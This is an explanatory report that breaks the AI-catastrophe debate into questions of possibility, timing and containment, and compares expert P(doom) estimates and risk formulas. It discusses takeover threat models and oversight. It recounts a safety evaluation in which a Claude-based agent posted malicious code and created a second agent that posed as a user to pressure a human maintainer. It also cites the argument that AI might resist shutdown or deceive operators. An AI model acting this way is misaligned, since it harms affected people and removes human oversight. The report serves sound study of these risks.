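# Three questions inside the AI risk debate: is catastrophe possible, when could it come, and can developers contain it?

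## The disagreement and the words used to describe it

Researchers, company heads and policymakers disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. For years the debate was mostly among specialists. In September 2026, researchers at Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, said publicly that AI might kill everyone within a decade. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) described such warnings as breaking into the mainstream. The two sides remain far apart, partly because people often answer different questions. One person says that a catastrophe could happen, another that it will not happen soon, and another that developers will keep their systems under control.

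### The range of expert opinion

Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, set out to explain why experts such as Roman Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun disagree so widely. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on the neural networks behind today's AI, treats it as effectively zero. Neither has softened his position since. IBTimes UK's *Artificial Intelligence Carries 99.9% Extinction Chance, University Safety Expert Warns* (2026) gives Yampolskiy's figure as 99.9% for extinction within a century. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that LeCun is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

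Paul Christiano's position is between them, though much closer to the worried end than it once was. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI, later headed safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. On 9 November 2026 he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, a public series hosted by the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, by speaking of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia). *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) gives his definition of a takeover: AI systems pursue their own goals and control what happens on Earth, and a president who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano put the chance of this within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hoped the chance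 would be lower because governments might slow development.

A week later, in an interview published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave a figure for a shorter period, putting the risk of takeover over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. Constantin (2026) adds, in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, that he spoke as a private citizen, not for the board.

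### P(doom) and what it leaves out

People in the field usually express such opinions as one number, P(doom), which is a person's probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The notation comes from probability theory, where P(x) stands for the probability of x. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) objects that it makes the figures look like measurements, and calls P(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Rain forecasts rest on physics and long records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash rest on a century of aviation data, but nobody has comparable data on extinction by AI. Hinton, whose own figure is 10% to 20%, largely agrees. Scribner quotes him telling CNN that anyone who offers such a number is making a wild guess.

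The objection is sound but incomplete. These numbers express how strongly somebody believes something, not measured frequencies. They also have a more practical defect, which becomes clear when the estimates are compared.

| Who | Estimate | Of what | Over what period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | effectively zero | existential catastrophe | not stated | Severin Field |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | a catastrophic outcome | not stated | Scribner |
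| Anthropic's head of alignment science | above 10% | the death of all humans | the next decade | Shendruk |
| Paul Christiano | nearer 10% than 1% | AI takeover | the next year | Patel |
| Paul Christiano | about 50%, at full speed | AI takeover | three years | Wells |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% | human extinction | a century | IBTimes UK |

The rows differ in outcome, period and conditions, so nobody can rank these people by their numbers alone. Some speakers mean literal extinction by "doom", as Scribner points out, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The choice of definition can double a figure. In 2023 Christiano gave two probabilities that could each be quoted as his "P(doom)": 22% for an AI takeover, and 46% for humanity somehow irreversibly spoiling its future within ten years of building powerful AI.

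Paraphrasing can also change the time frame. The Anthropic researcher in the table wrote "within the next decade" in September 2026. A few lines after quoting the remark, Shendruk restates it as a chance of destruction by 2030, which shortens the period from ten years to about four.

Loose wording explains only part of the spread. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts in AI and forecasting how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. Some were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. According to Shendruk, individual answers in nearly every group ranged from 0% to about 75%. Specialists in existential risk had the highest group median, at 4.75%. The answers are too old to show what the same people would say now, but they do show that a large disagreement remains even when everyone uses the same definition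 and deadline. A single percentage also doesn't show the reasons for that disagreement.

### Catastrophe, AGI, superintelligence and alignment

In this report, "AI catastrophe" means that AI causes human extinction, the collapse of civilisation or deaths on a comparable scale. If a study uses a different threshold, we give it alongside the study's numbers. A takeover in Christiano's sense would not necessarily meet this definition. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during or shortly after a takeover, though he also describes a version in which people survive but lose the power to decide their own future.

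Scribner reports that experts worry about two broad routes to catastrophe. People might use very capable AI as a weapon, for example to develop a biological agent, or they might lose control of the AI itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. According to the report, experts disagree about how likely this is and how severe it would be.

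Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly AI that matches skilled humans at most cognitive work, but researchers use different thresholds. Severin Field told the experts in his survey to count a system as AGI only if it is better at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics than the best human scientists. Someone who expects AI to match a competent office worker in 2028 and the best physicist in 2045 could give either year as the date of AGI.

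Superintelligence, further up the scale, means AI far beyond the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. Christiano told Patel that there is perhaps a one-in-three chance of it within a year if developers do not slow down. He described these systems as much better than humans at almost everything, and said humans would have very little chance of competing with them or controlling them. That description includes an opinion about control, so a listener who thinks people could keep a very clever machine in check might accept his estimate of the timing but reject his claim about control.

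Alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. An intelligent system is not necessarily aligned, since it can be very good at reaching the wrong goals. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method that Christiano helped to invent, illustrates the difficulty. People rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give answers that earn high ratings. According to Shivaune Field's report of the lectures, Hinton objects that producing answers people like is different from pursuing the goals they intended.

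Christiano told the Toronto audience about a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude pursued its task in a way nobody had wanted. The agent posted malicious code to a public software site. When a human maintainer stood in the way, it created a second agent, which posed as a user of the software and argued that the request was reasonable.

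### Cruxes and double crux

A crux is a question that would change a person's conclusion if they answered it differently. The term is common in the rationality community, a loose network of people who try to improve their reasoning and have long argued about AI risk. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) runs workshops for that community and teaches "double crux", a method in which two people who disagree look together for one question whose answer would change both their minds.

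CFAR's example is school uniforms. One person thinks middle-school pupils should wear them, and another thinks they should not. They look for another statement they disagree about, one that would lead the supporter to give up on uniforms if it turned out false and the opponent to accept them if it turned out true. The statement might be that uniforms soften class divisions, because rich and poor pupils can no longer judge one another by their clothes. Both people now accept that if the statement about class (B) is true, then pupils should wear uniforms (A), and that if B is false, then A is false.

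They have not settled whether pupils should wear uniforms, but they agree on what would settle it. B is easier to check, because one could see whether divisions lessened at a school that introduced uniforms.

The procedure starts with defining terms and choosing a specific case. CFAR observes that disagreements often disappear at this stage because the ambiguity is gone. Each person then writes down their own cruxes before hearing the other's, and they compare lists. When they find a shared crux, they imagine learning the answer and check honestly whether it would change their minds.

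Double crux does not always work. If someone has eight reasons for a view and any five would be enough, no single reason is a crux. Duncan Sabien, who wrote CFAR's account of the method, calls the handbook version preliminary and tentative. *Double Crux* presents the method as a practice that people have found useful, and evidence from its use on AI risk comes later.

### Three claims that can all be true

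Suppose three colleagues are arguing. Mara says advanced AI is dangerous because a machine could one day design and release a disease that kills most people. Tom replies that nobody will build such a machine for decades. Priya thinks neither of them needs to worry, since operators can switch off a machine that misbehaves. Each believes the other two are wrong.

Suppose engineers first build a machine with this ability in 2075, it begins to prepare the disease, and its operators notice in time and cut the power. All three colleagues would be right. Mara made a claim about what a machine could do, Tom about when it would exist, and Priya about whether people could stop it. Mara would contradict Tom only if she also said that the machine was coming soon, and Priya only if she said that it would hide its preparations or prevent the shutdown. The word "dangerous" can make this compatibility easy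 to miss, because people use it both for things that can do great harm and for things that probably will.

The claims in this debate concern three questions. The possibility question is whether anyone can build an AI system able to cause a catastrophe. The timing question is when such a system could first exist, if it is possible. The containment question is whether developers, with whatever help society gives them, would keep such systems from causing a catastrophe once they exist.

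Speakers seldom keep to one question. LeCun touched on all three at a press event in Seoul in October 2026, which 박 (2026) covered for a Korean news site in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He called an AI takeover science fiction, which sounds like a denial that it is possible. He said current AI is not smart enough to control humanity, a claim about the present that leaves open whether later systems could be. He also said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft, which is a claim about containment. His near-zero figure could rest on any or all of these claims.

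A sceptic who gives reassuring answers to all three questions is hard to persuade, because they can change one answer and still not expect a catastrophe soon. Someone who does expect one soon has to give the worrying answer to all three, so changing any one answer would change their conclusion.

Severin Field's survey gives some evidence that experts combine answers to the three questions freely. Of 111 respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Those shares add up to 119%, so if everyone rated both statements, at least 19% must have agreed with both. Only about one in ten of the people he wrote to replied, so the percentages may not hold for the field as a whole, but the overlap still shows that some experts hold both views.

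In the same survey, experts who thought that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI also tended to think that AI will remain a tool without goals of its own and that others overstate the risk. Views on whether AGI is too distant to matter were strongly correlated with these answers. People may therefore not treat the questions of possibility, timing and control as separate, even though they are logically distinct. The following sections test whether the dispute divides along these three questions.

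## Splitting the dispute into three questions

Taken together, the worrying answers to the questions of possibility, timing and containment make an argument:

1. It is possible to build an AI system able to cause a catastrophe.
2. If it is possible, someone will build such a system by a given date, H.
3. If someone does, developers and the rest of society will fail to contain it.
4. So AI will cause a catastrophe.

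In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers recommends setting out speculative arguments this way so that opponents can see what they have to deny and work out what denying it would commit them to.

Few people accept or reject such premises outright. They hold them with more or less confidence, which turns the argument into a formula:

**risk by date H = π × F(H) × (1 − q)**

Here π is the probability that building a catastrophe-capable system is possible. F(H) is the probability that such a system exists by date H, if it is possible. q is the probability that developers and society contain the system, if it exists, so 1 − q is the probability that they fail. We can multiply π, F(H) and 1 − q because each assumes that the earlier conditions hold. Someone estimating q therefore has to imagine that the dangerous system is already running and ask whether developers and society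 would contain it.

The formula simplifies in two ways. It gives the risk from systems that arrive by H, although the catastrophe might follow some years later. It also uses the same q for every arrival date, although a system that arrives early may be harder to contain than one that arrives late.

### Three people and two totals

Suppose A, B and C each estimate the risk for the same date, say 2050.

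| Person | π | F(H) | q | Chance that the system arrives by H | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 85.5% | about 21% |
| B | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.999 | 85.5% | about 0.09% |
| C | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.1 | about 24% | about 21% |

A and B agree about everything except containment. A thinks it has a one in four chance of failing and B thinks it has a one in a thousand chance, so A's overall estimate of the risk of catastrophe is 250 times B's. Arguing about how fast AI is improving wouldn't bring them closer, because they already agree on that.

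A and C have the same total for different reasons. A expects the system to arrive and thinks developers will probably cope, while C doubts that it will arrive by 2050 and thinks people would be almost helpless if it did. A survey that asked only for P(doom) would record them as agreeing. If they learned tomorrow that such a system exists, their first two numbers would both become 1, and A's risk would rise to 25% and C's to 90%. A later deadline would also separate them. If H is so distant that both put F(H) at 1, A's total is about 24% and C's is about 86%.

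They may want different policies as well. Raising q by one percentage point lowers A's risk by about 0.86 of a point and C's by about 0.24. Lowering F(H) by one point lowers A's risk by about 0.24 of a point and C's by about 0.86. If a government could buy a point of either at the same price, A should ask for better containment and C for delay. Real programmes don't come in one-point units, but the example shows why an official who knows only that two advisers both said "21%" can't tell what they would advise.

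Because the formula is a product, the ratio between any two people's totals is the product of the ratios between their separate answers. For example, A's F(H) is 3.6 times C's, but C's 1 − q is 3.6 times A's, so these two differences cancel.

### Harmful goals and values

The value of q can obscure much of the disagreement. B might choose 0.999 because B is confident that operators will catch and stop any system that turns on them, or because B believes AI systems will never have harmful goals. The formula has no separate term for the second belief, so it counts a system that is harmless by nature as contained, even though nobody did anything to contain it.

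One can separate the two by writing 1 − q as g × (1 − r), where g is the probability that the system works towards a harmful end and r is the probability that people stop it if it does. A's 0.25 is compatible with very different opinions. A may think that only one system in four would have harmful ends but that nobody could stop it (g = 0.25, r = 0). Or A may think that harmful ends are certain but that people would stop the system three times out of four (g = 1, r = 0.75). A would want to spend money on how developers train a system's goals in the first case, and on monitoring and shutdown in the second.

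The harmful goal might come from a user, such as a terrorist, rather than from the AI itself. In that case, a system that faithfully does what its user intends is more dangerous than one that does not. Aligning an AI with its user therefore lowers the part of g that comes from the AI's own goals, but leaves the part that comes from users' goals unchanged or raises it.

Each of the three questions contains smaller ones. The wiki page *List of disagreements in AI safety* lists dozens, under headings that include "AI timelines" and "Probability of doom". The "Probability of doom" section covers how hard alignment is, whether competing developers will cut corners on safety, whether small failures will come before large ones, and whether anyone would notice a failure in time. These all bear on containment. Another section, on "takeoff", concerns how quickly AI goes from below human ability to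 far above it. Takeoff speed affects both timing and containment, since a fast takeoff brings the dangerous system closer and leaves less time to react. According to the page, some or most of the listed disagreements might come from people using the same words differently.

The formula gives the probability of a catastrophe but doesn't include values. People with identical numbers can still disagree about whether a 21% risk is worth taking to cure diseases, or even about which outcomes are bad. Chalmers writes that we are "uncertain about both facts and values". He thinks the wholesale replacement of humans by machines would plausibly be bad from a human point of view, but that one could argue it would be good from a neutral one, if the value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity.

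### Four other ways of dividing the risk

Other writers have divided the subject differently, and comparing their schemes with the three questions shows which distinctions each of them found useful.

Chalmers was asking about an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines, which in turn design still better ones. He argues that there will be human-level AI before long, that AI more intelligent than any human will follow soon after, and that AI as far beyond the best human as the best human is beyond a mouse will follow soon after that. By "before long" he means within centuries, and by "soon after" within decades. Each step therefore makes a claim about both possibility and timing, but the periods are long enough to make the timing easy to accept. Writing in 2010, Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but thought it more likely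 than not by 2100. A critic could therefore deny that it would come by 2040 without rejecting his first premise.

Each step also includes the qualifier "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps humans or machines from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or other disaster, a lack of interest, or active prevention, for example by law. In the three-question formula, defeaters lower F(H) because they stop the system from arriving. Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters concerned motivation. He avoided defining a defeater as anything that would prevent an intelligence explosion, because that would make the conclusion almost trivial. Estimates of q can run into the same problem. If "containment" means whatever prevents a catastrophe, premise 3 amounts to the claim that a catastrophe will follow. An estimate of q is therefore informative only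 if the person making it specifies the means that are supposed to work.

Chalmers ends his three-step argument at superintelligence, without claiming that it will do harm. He discusses control separately, in terms of constraints on an AI's values and abilities and constraints on its relations with humans.

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, extended the argument to catastrophe. It concerns systems that make and carry out plans, understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science or strategy. Carlsmith gave each of six premises a credence (a degree of belief), assuming the earlier premises were true.

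| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Credence | Where it falls |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | possibility and timing |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | timing |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | containment (goals) |
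| Some systems in use do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | containment |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | containment |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | values |

The product of the six credences is about 5%. The first two multiply to 52%, which roughly corresponds to π × F(H). The next three multiply to about 10%, so Carlsmith's q was about 0.9. He thought humanity would probably cope even if such systems were feasible and people had strong reasons to build them. He included the final premise because someone might expect the AI systems to use their power well, and q doesn't cover that view.

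By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He asked readers to treat all the numbers as tentative. When he assigned low and high probabilities to the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He regarded the product of the probabilities as a lower bound, because systems might seize power without every premise being true. For instance, someone might build them out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. The estimate excludes the risk from people misusing AI that obeys them.

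Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start at the other end, with the ways in which humanity might survive. They describe four:

- **Technical plateau:** the science is too hard, and AI never becomes extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals give it no reason to destroy humanity.
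- **Oversight:** some powerful systems do have that goal, and people reliably detect and disable them.

The four are layers of protection, and humanity is destroyed only if all of them fail. The probability of destruction is therefore the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails given the first failure, and so on. Cappelen and colleagues calculate this probability for several imaginary people. A pessimist who gives each layer a 10% chance of working gets a 66% chance of destruction, and a strong optimist who gives each 90% gets 0.01%. A ninefold difference in confidence in each layer thus produces a 6,561-fold difference in the probability of destruction.

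A technical plateau means the answer to the possibility question is no. The last two stories together make up q, one covering the AI's goals and the other human control. The cultural plateau is harder to place because a ban, like containment, is something people do to protect themselves. But it belongs in F(H) because it works by stopping the system from existing. One of the imaginary people, the "alignment fan", gives the four stories chances of 10%, 20%, 50% and 40%. In the formula, these become π = 0.9, F = 0.8 and q = 0.7, which gives 21.6%, almost the same total as A and C.

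The authors argue that people who rely on different stories about how humanity survives should act differently. Someone who hopes for a technical plateau needs to do very little to prevent extinction. Someone who relies on oversight should work hard to prevent accidents. But someone who relies on a ban has a reason to make political use of accidents, because a frightening one may persuade governments to agree to it. Two of these people could have the same P(doom) and still disagree about whether a safety measure that prevents a moderate accident makes humanity safer in the long run.

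The fourth scheme comes from economics. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider "transformative" AI, which does every economically valuable task better than humans. They use four probabilities. The first, p₁, is the chance that it arrives within a chosen period. The second, p₂, is the chance that it then takes over the most important decisions, so that humans can no longer interfere. The third, p₃, is the chance that its goals conflict with human flourishing when it does. The fourth, p₄, is the chance that an AI with good goals at first is not "corrigible", meaning that its goals do not adjust as new facts come to light or do not stay sound while it improves itself. There are two routes to doom, so their equation has two terms:

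**p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄**

The first term covers an AI that has bad goals from the start, and the second covers one whose goals are good at the takeover but go wrong later. The arrival probability p₁ corresponds to π × F(H) in the three-question formula, and the rest of the equation corresponds to 1 − q. Unlike that formula, the equation separates the loss of human control from harm. Doom requires an AI takeover in this scheme, but so does the best outcome, in which a well-meaning AI runs an economy growing much faster than any in history.

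Growiec and Prettner use their own illustrative values to show that different assumptions can produce a similar p(doom). Someone who knows nothing and assigns 50% to every probability gets 19%. Someone who is certain that transformative AI will arrive, but assigns 30% each to takeover and initial misalignment and 50% to later failure, gets 20%. In the formula, q is about 0.63 for the first person and about 0.8 for the second. Growiec and Prettner add that such scenarios are not equivalent even when p(doom) is the same, because the chances of great prosperity and of ordinary growth differ.

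Their main calculation does include values. It imagines a benevolent planner who weighs faster growth against the risk of extinction. A planner with a realistic aversion to risk would pay a great deal to reduce even a small extinction risk, and might prefer not to develop transformative AI if the risk cannot be eliminated. The answer can change if extra wealth can improve human welfare without limit, because the possible gains may then outweigh the possibility of extinction on average. The two cases use the same probabilities but different assumptions about how much good more wealth can do.

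| Scheme | Possibility | Timing | Containment | Outside the three questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chalmers | the three steps | "before long", "soon after", defeaters | constraints on AI, outside the argument itself | which outcomes are good |
| Carlsmith | premise 1 | premises 1 and 2 | premises 3 to 5 | premise 6 |
| Cappelen and colleagues | technical plateau | cultural plateau | alignment, oversight | – |
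| Growiec and Prettner | p₁ | p₁ | p₂, p₃, p₄ | the welfare value of each outcome |

Only Cappelen and colleagues treat possibility as a separate factor. They can do this because they look ahead a few thousand years, so timing matters little. The other three schemes combine possibility with a time period. The three schemes that extend to catastrophe all divide containment into smaller parts, and each treats the AI's goals separately. A split into three questions is therefore coarse on containment, where these writers saw the most to argue about, but it has the advantage of separating "never" from "not yet", which a sceptic may well conflate.

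### The multiple-stage fallacy

All these schemes multiply probabilities, and some people think that doing so over many steps gives answers that are far too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI risk for longer than almost anyone, made the best-known version of this objection, using an election forecast as his example. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave him about a 50% chance at each, and arrived at 2%. By the following March Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, while prediction markets put it at 74%.

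Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, finds three errors in reasoning of this kind:

- People do not really make the later probabilities conditional on the earlier ones. A world in which Trump had won four stages was one in which he was a much stronger candidate than Silver had supposed, and it is hard to change one's mind that far about an event one is only imagining.
- People overlook other routes to the same result. *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a reference page on the argument, points out that Trump collected enough delegates at Silver's fifth stage for the sixth, a fight at the party convention, never to take place.
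- People prefer probabilities near the middle of the scale. Anyone who avoids figures like 90% for fear of sounding overconfident can make almost any event look improbable by adding stages.

Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should use the method. He had called Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chances of cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) an egregious example. Kaufman disagreed with Yudkowsky's conclusion. His probabilities were already conditional, and he knew of only one likely route to success. He also wanted to see more examples of how well the method had worked before anyone called it a fallacy. That request is fair, because one surprising election does not show that the method usually fails, and a 2% forecast can be reasonable even when the event happens.

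Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute applied the objection to Carlsmith. *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. Soares suspected that the number came largely from the method. As a test, he proposed listing the requirements for survival too. If humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research community, moderate probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% give only a 22.5% chance of survival.

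Carlsmith answered that some claims do need several things to be true. Being struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery, is improbable because it has three parts, and combining them would hide that. The skill lies in finding the subject's own divisions. If several steps share a cause, such as general incompetence in governments, that cause should be a separate premise. He thought three premises were close to the minimum for AI risk: advanced AI arrives, alignment proves a real problem, and humanity fails to solve it and dies. Reasonable people can be unsure of each for different reasons. Humanity might survive without meeting every requirement on Soares's list, for instance if AI came within 20 years and alignment turned out to be easy.

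Soares is right about the arithmetic, and it affects some of the figures above. The "moderate optimist" of Cappelen and colleagues gives each of four survival stories a 50% chance and gets a risk of 6.25%, or 1 in 2⁴. They use this example to support a risk of at least 5%, but adding a fifth story at 50% would lower the figure to about 3%. The effect is weaker with three factors than with six, but somebody who sets π, F(H) and q to 0.5 each will still get 12.5% without having learned anything about AI.

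*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* argues that the error can also run in the other direction, making disaster seem too likely, when an argument lists alternative routes to it. If five independent routes each have a 20% chance, the chance of at least one is 67%, and a writer who wants a high number can get one by adding more routes.

People's answers to separate questions can show where they disagree, even if their totals are distorted. In an appendix, Carlsmith shortened his argument to three premises, with credences of 65% that the systems become feasible by 2070, 35% that aligned ones are much harder to build, and 20% that misaligned ones then disempower humanity. Soares gave the same premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which makes the chance of catastrophe 77%, compared with Carlsmith's 5%. Before rounding, his total is about 17 times as large. The difference over timing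 accounts for a factor of only 1.3, and the two differences over containment together account for a factor of 13. Both men may have moved their numbers towards the middle or the extremes out of habit, but it would take a very large distortion to make timing their main disagreement.

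## Is an AI catastrophe possible?

Carlsmith and Soares disagreed much more about containment than about whether anyone could build dangerous AI. Others dispute that it could be built, often by calling the idea science fiction. That phrase can mean that nobody could ever build it, that nobody yet knows how, or only that sensible people should not spend time on it.

### Four senses of "possible"

The word "possible" has at least four senses in this debate:

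- **Conceivable:** the description contains no contradiction. A married bachelor fails this test, but an engine that runs forever without fuel passes it.
- **Physically possible:** the laws of nature allow it. They rule out the engine, but not a crewed ship to another star.
- **Buildable:** engineers could make it with methods they have or can foresee. That is true of a crewed ship to Mars, but not of the starship.
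- **Worth planning for:** it is probable enough, given the stakes, to justify preparing for it. Very few hotels burn down in any year, but hotels still install sprinklers.

In the three-question formula, π is the probability that a system capable of causing a catastrophe is physically possible and that somebody could eventually build it. Judging whether somebody could build it already involves timing, because what engineers can foresee depends on how far ahead they look. Whether a catastrophe is worth planning for depends on the formula's whole product, including the containment term. How small a probability can justify action is a separate question.

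Superintelligence can be worth planning for even if nobody can yet say how to build it. RAND, an American research institute, has published a strategy for what it calls an uncertain path to superintelligence. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, RAND mainly argues that the United States should spend money now to keep its options open because so much about the next phase of AI is unknown.

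Speakers often move from one sense of "possible" to another without noticing. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview with Cerf (2026), the machine-learning pioneer Michael Jordan declined to call superintelligence absurd, but he called it "a science-fiction term" and said that such talk does harm when it dominates the discourse. He thus granted that superintelligence is conceivable and denied that it deserves so much attention, but his answer left open whether anyone could build it.

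People worried about AI tend to slip from "we can't rule it out" to "we must act now". The MIT physicist Max Tegmark made both claims in a 2023 interview recorded by Griffiths (2023). He said it had always been obvious that an AI vastly smarter than humans could "in principle" wipe them out, and later called the matter "very imminent". The first claim alone does not support the second, but he also gave reasons for urgency, including the speed at which AI had learned to use language and the commercial pressure on developers.

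Experts can interpret the question of whether AI poses an existential threat in different ways. When The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, asked several of them, Niusha Shafiabady of the Australian Catholic University said yes, because leading models are rapidly gaining general-purpose abilities. Another contributor wrote that if existential risks are anywhere, "they're in our decisions". Both could be right, because the first answer is about what AI can do and the second is about what people will do with it.

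### The argument for possibility

The case that an AI catastrophe is physically possible has three premises:

1. Human brains are physical systems with general intelligence, so the laws of nature allow a physical system to have it.
2. Nothing we know of caps intelligence at the human level.
3. A sufficiently capable system could defeat human defences and kill or disempower everyone.

The first two premises concern machines' ability to outthink every human, and the third concerns what a system could do with that ability. Someone could accept that machines will gain it and still doubt that thinking is enough to kill eight billion people spread across the planet.

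#### Brains and present methods

Few people on either side deny the first premise, that human-level intelligence can in principle be built. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute who thinks the fear of extinction is unfounded, apparently accepts it. According to Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, an automatic summary of a debate she took part in, she grants this and agrees that the brain can be considered a machine, but adds that human intelligence is specialised for human problems and needs. The brain does not prove that silicon can do the same work, since the biological material might matter. But a catastrophe requires only certain behaviour, and a machine that planned an attack without inner experience would be just as dangerous.

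The main objection is that present methods cannot produce human-level AI. LeCun argues this by comparing a language model's training data with what a child sees, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reported on 30 November. A typical large language model trains on about 20 trillion tokens (pieces of text roughly a word long). Nearly all the public text on the internet comes to 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or about 100 terabytes. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second, so the child has also taken in roughly 100 terabytes of visual data. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI, because text leaves out most of what a child learns about the physical world.

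The comparison counts bytes without measuring how much a learner gets out of them. One moment of vision is nearly identical to the next, and people born blind grow up with normal intelligence without any visual input. The conclusion is also narrow, since developers already train leading models on images as well as text, and by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun left Meta to build "world models" at his own start-up because he considers large language models a dead end. If he is right, people will build human-level AI another way, perhaps later, which would lower F(H) for early dates but leave π unchanged.

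By late 2026 there was also evidence about how far present methods can go. In June 2023 LeCun told Griffiths that the language models of the day could not reason or plan, and bet that they would disappear within five years. With 18 months left, such models still dominate the field. Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Three years earlier, the company was saying that its models were good at grade-school arithmetic. In November a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. According to Imperatrice (2026), in *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »*, Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, took the proof as a sign that superintelligence is arriving.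 LeCun questioned whether an AI that still cannot drive should be called superintelligent.

These results refute the claim that such systems cannot reason well enough to do difficult new work. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) reports that Mitchell still holds that AI does not think or reason as humans do. She may be right, but a proof can be valid, and an attack plan could work, even if the AI that produced it does not reason as humans do.

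LeCun's remark about driving is stronger, since mathematical ability is not general ability and mathematics is done entirely on paper. But the gap between mathematical and physical ability would protect people only if a dangerous system had to do its own physical work, and it might be able to persuade or pay humans to do it. The objection therefore affects the question of timing and, to some extent, the third premise, but it does little to weaken the first. Forecasters on both sides of the risk debate tend to expect very powerful AI by 2100.

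#### The human level as a ceiling

The best human thinkers are unlikely to be close to the best possible. A human brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts, while a data centre has neither limit. Engineers can also copy a trained system thousands of times, so whatever one copy has learned, the others have too.

Mukunda objects that the more one knows, the harder it becomes to learn more. If each discovery takes more effort than the last, nobody can project AI's recent gains forward in a straight line. LeCun similarly told Griffiths that every process that looks exponential eventually levels off, though he did not know when AI progress would.

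Both points count against an endless explosion of intelligence, but neither shows that AI must stop at the human level. AI has already passed that level in parts of mathematics, where it has solved problems that every human who tried had failed to solve. Diminishing returns also affect humans, so they need not close the gap between a machine and the people trying to stop it. A machine with limited intelligence can still be dangerous if it is far enough ahead of them.

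#### Tools without drives

One of two objections to the third premise is that AI systems don't want anything. Mitchell told Griffiths that they have no desires or agency and are tools that people use. LeCun expects future machines to lack the human drive to dominate. He argued that humans, like baboons and chimpanzees, have that drive because they evolved in social groups with hierarchies, whereas orangutans have no wish to dominate anybody.

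Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Hinton, replied that an AI system could seek dominance without an evolved drive to do so. Almost any goal is easier to reach if the system pursuing it survives and controls its surroundings. A system trained to reach a harmless goal might therefore resist being switched off or deceive its operators.

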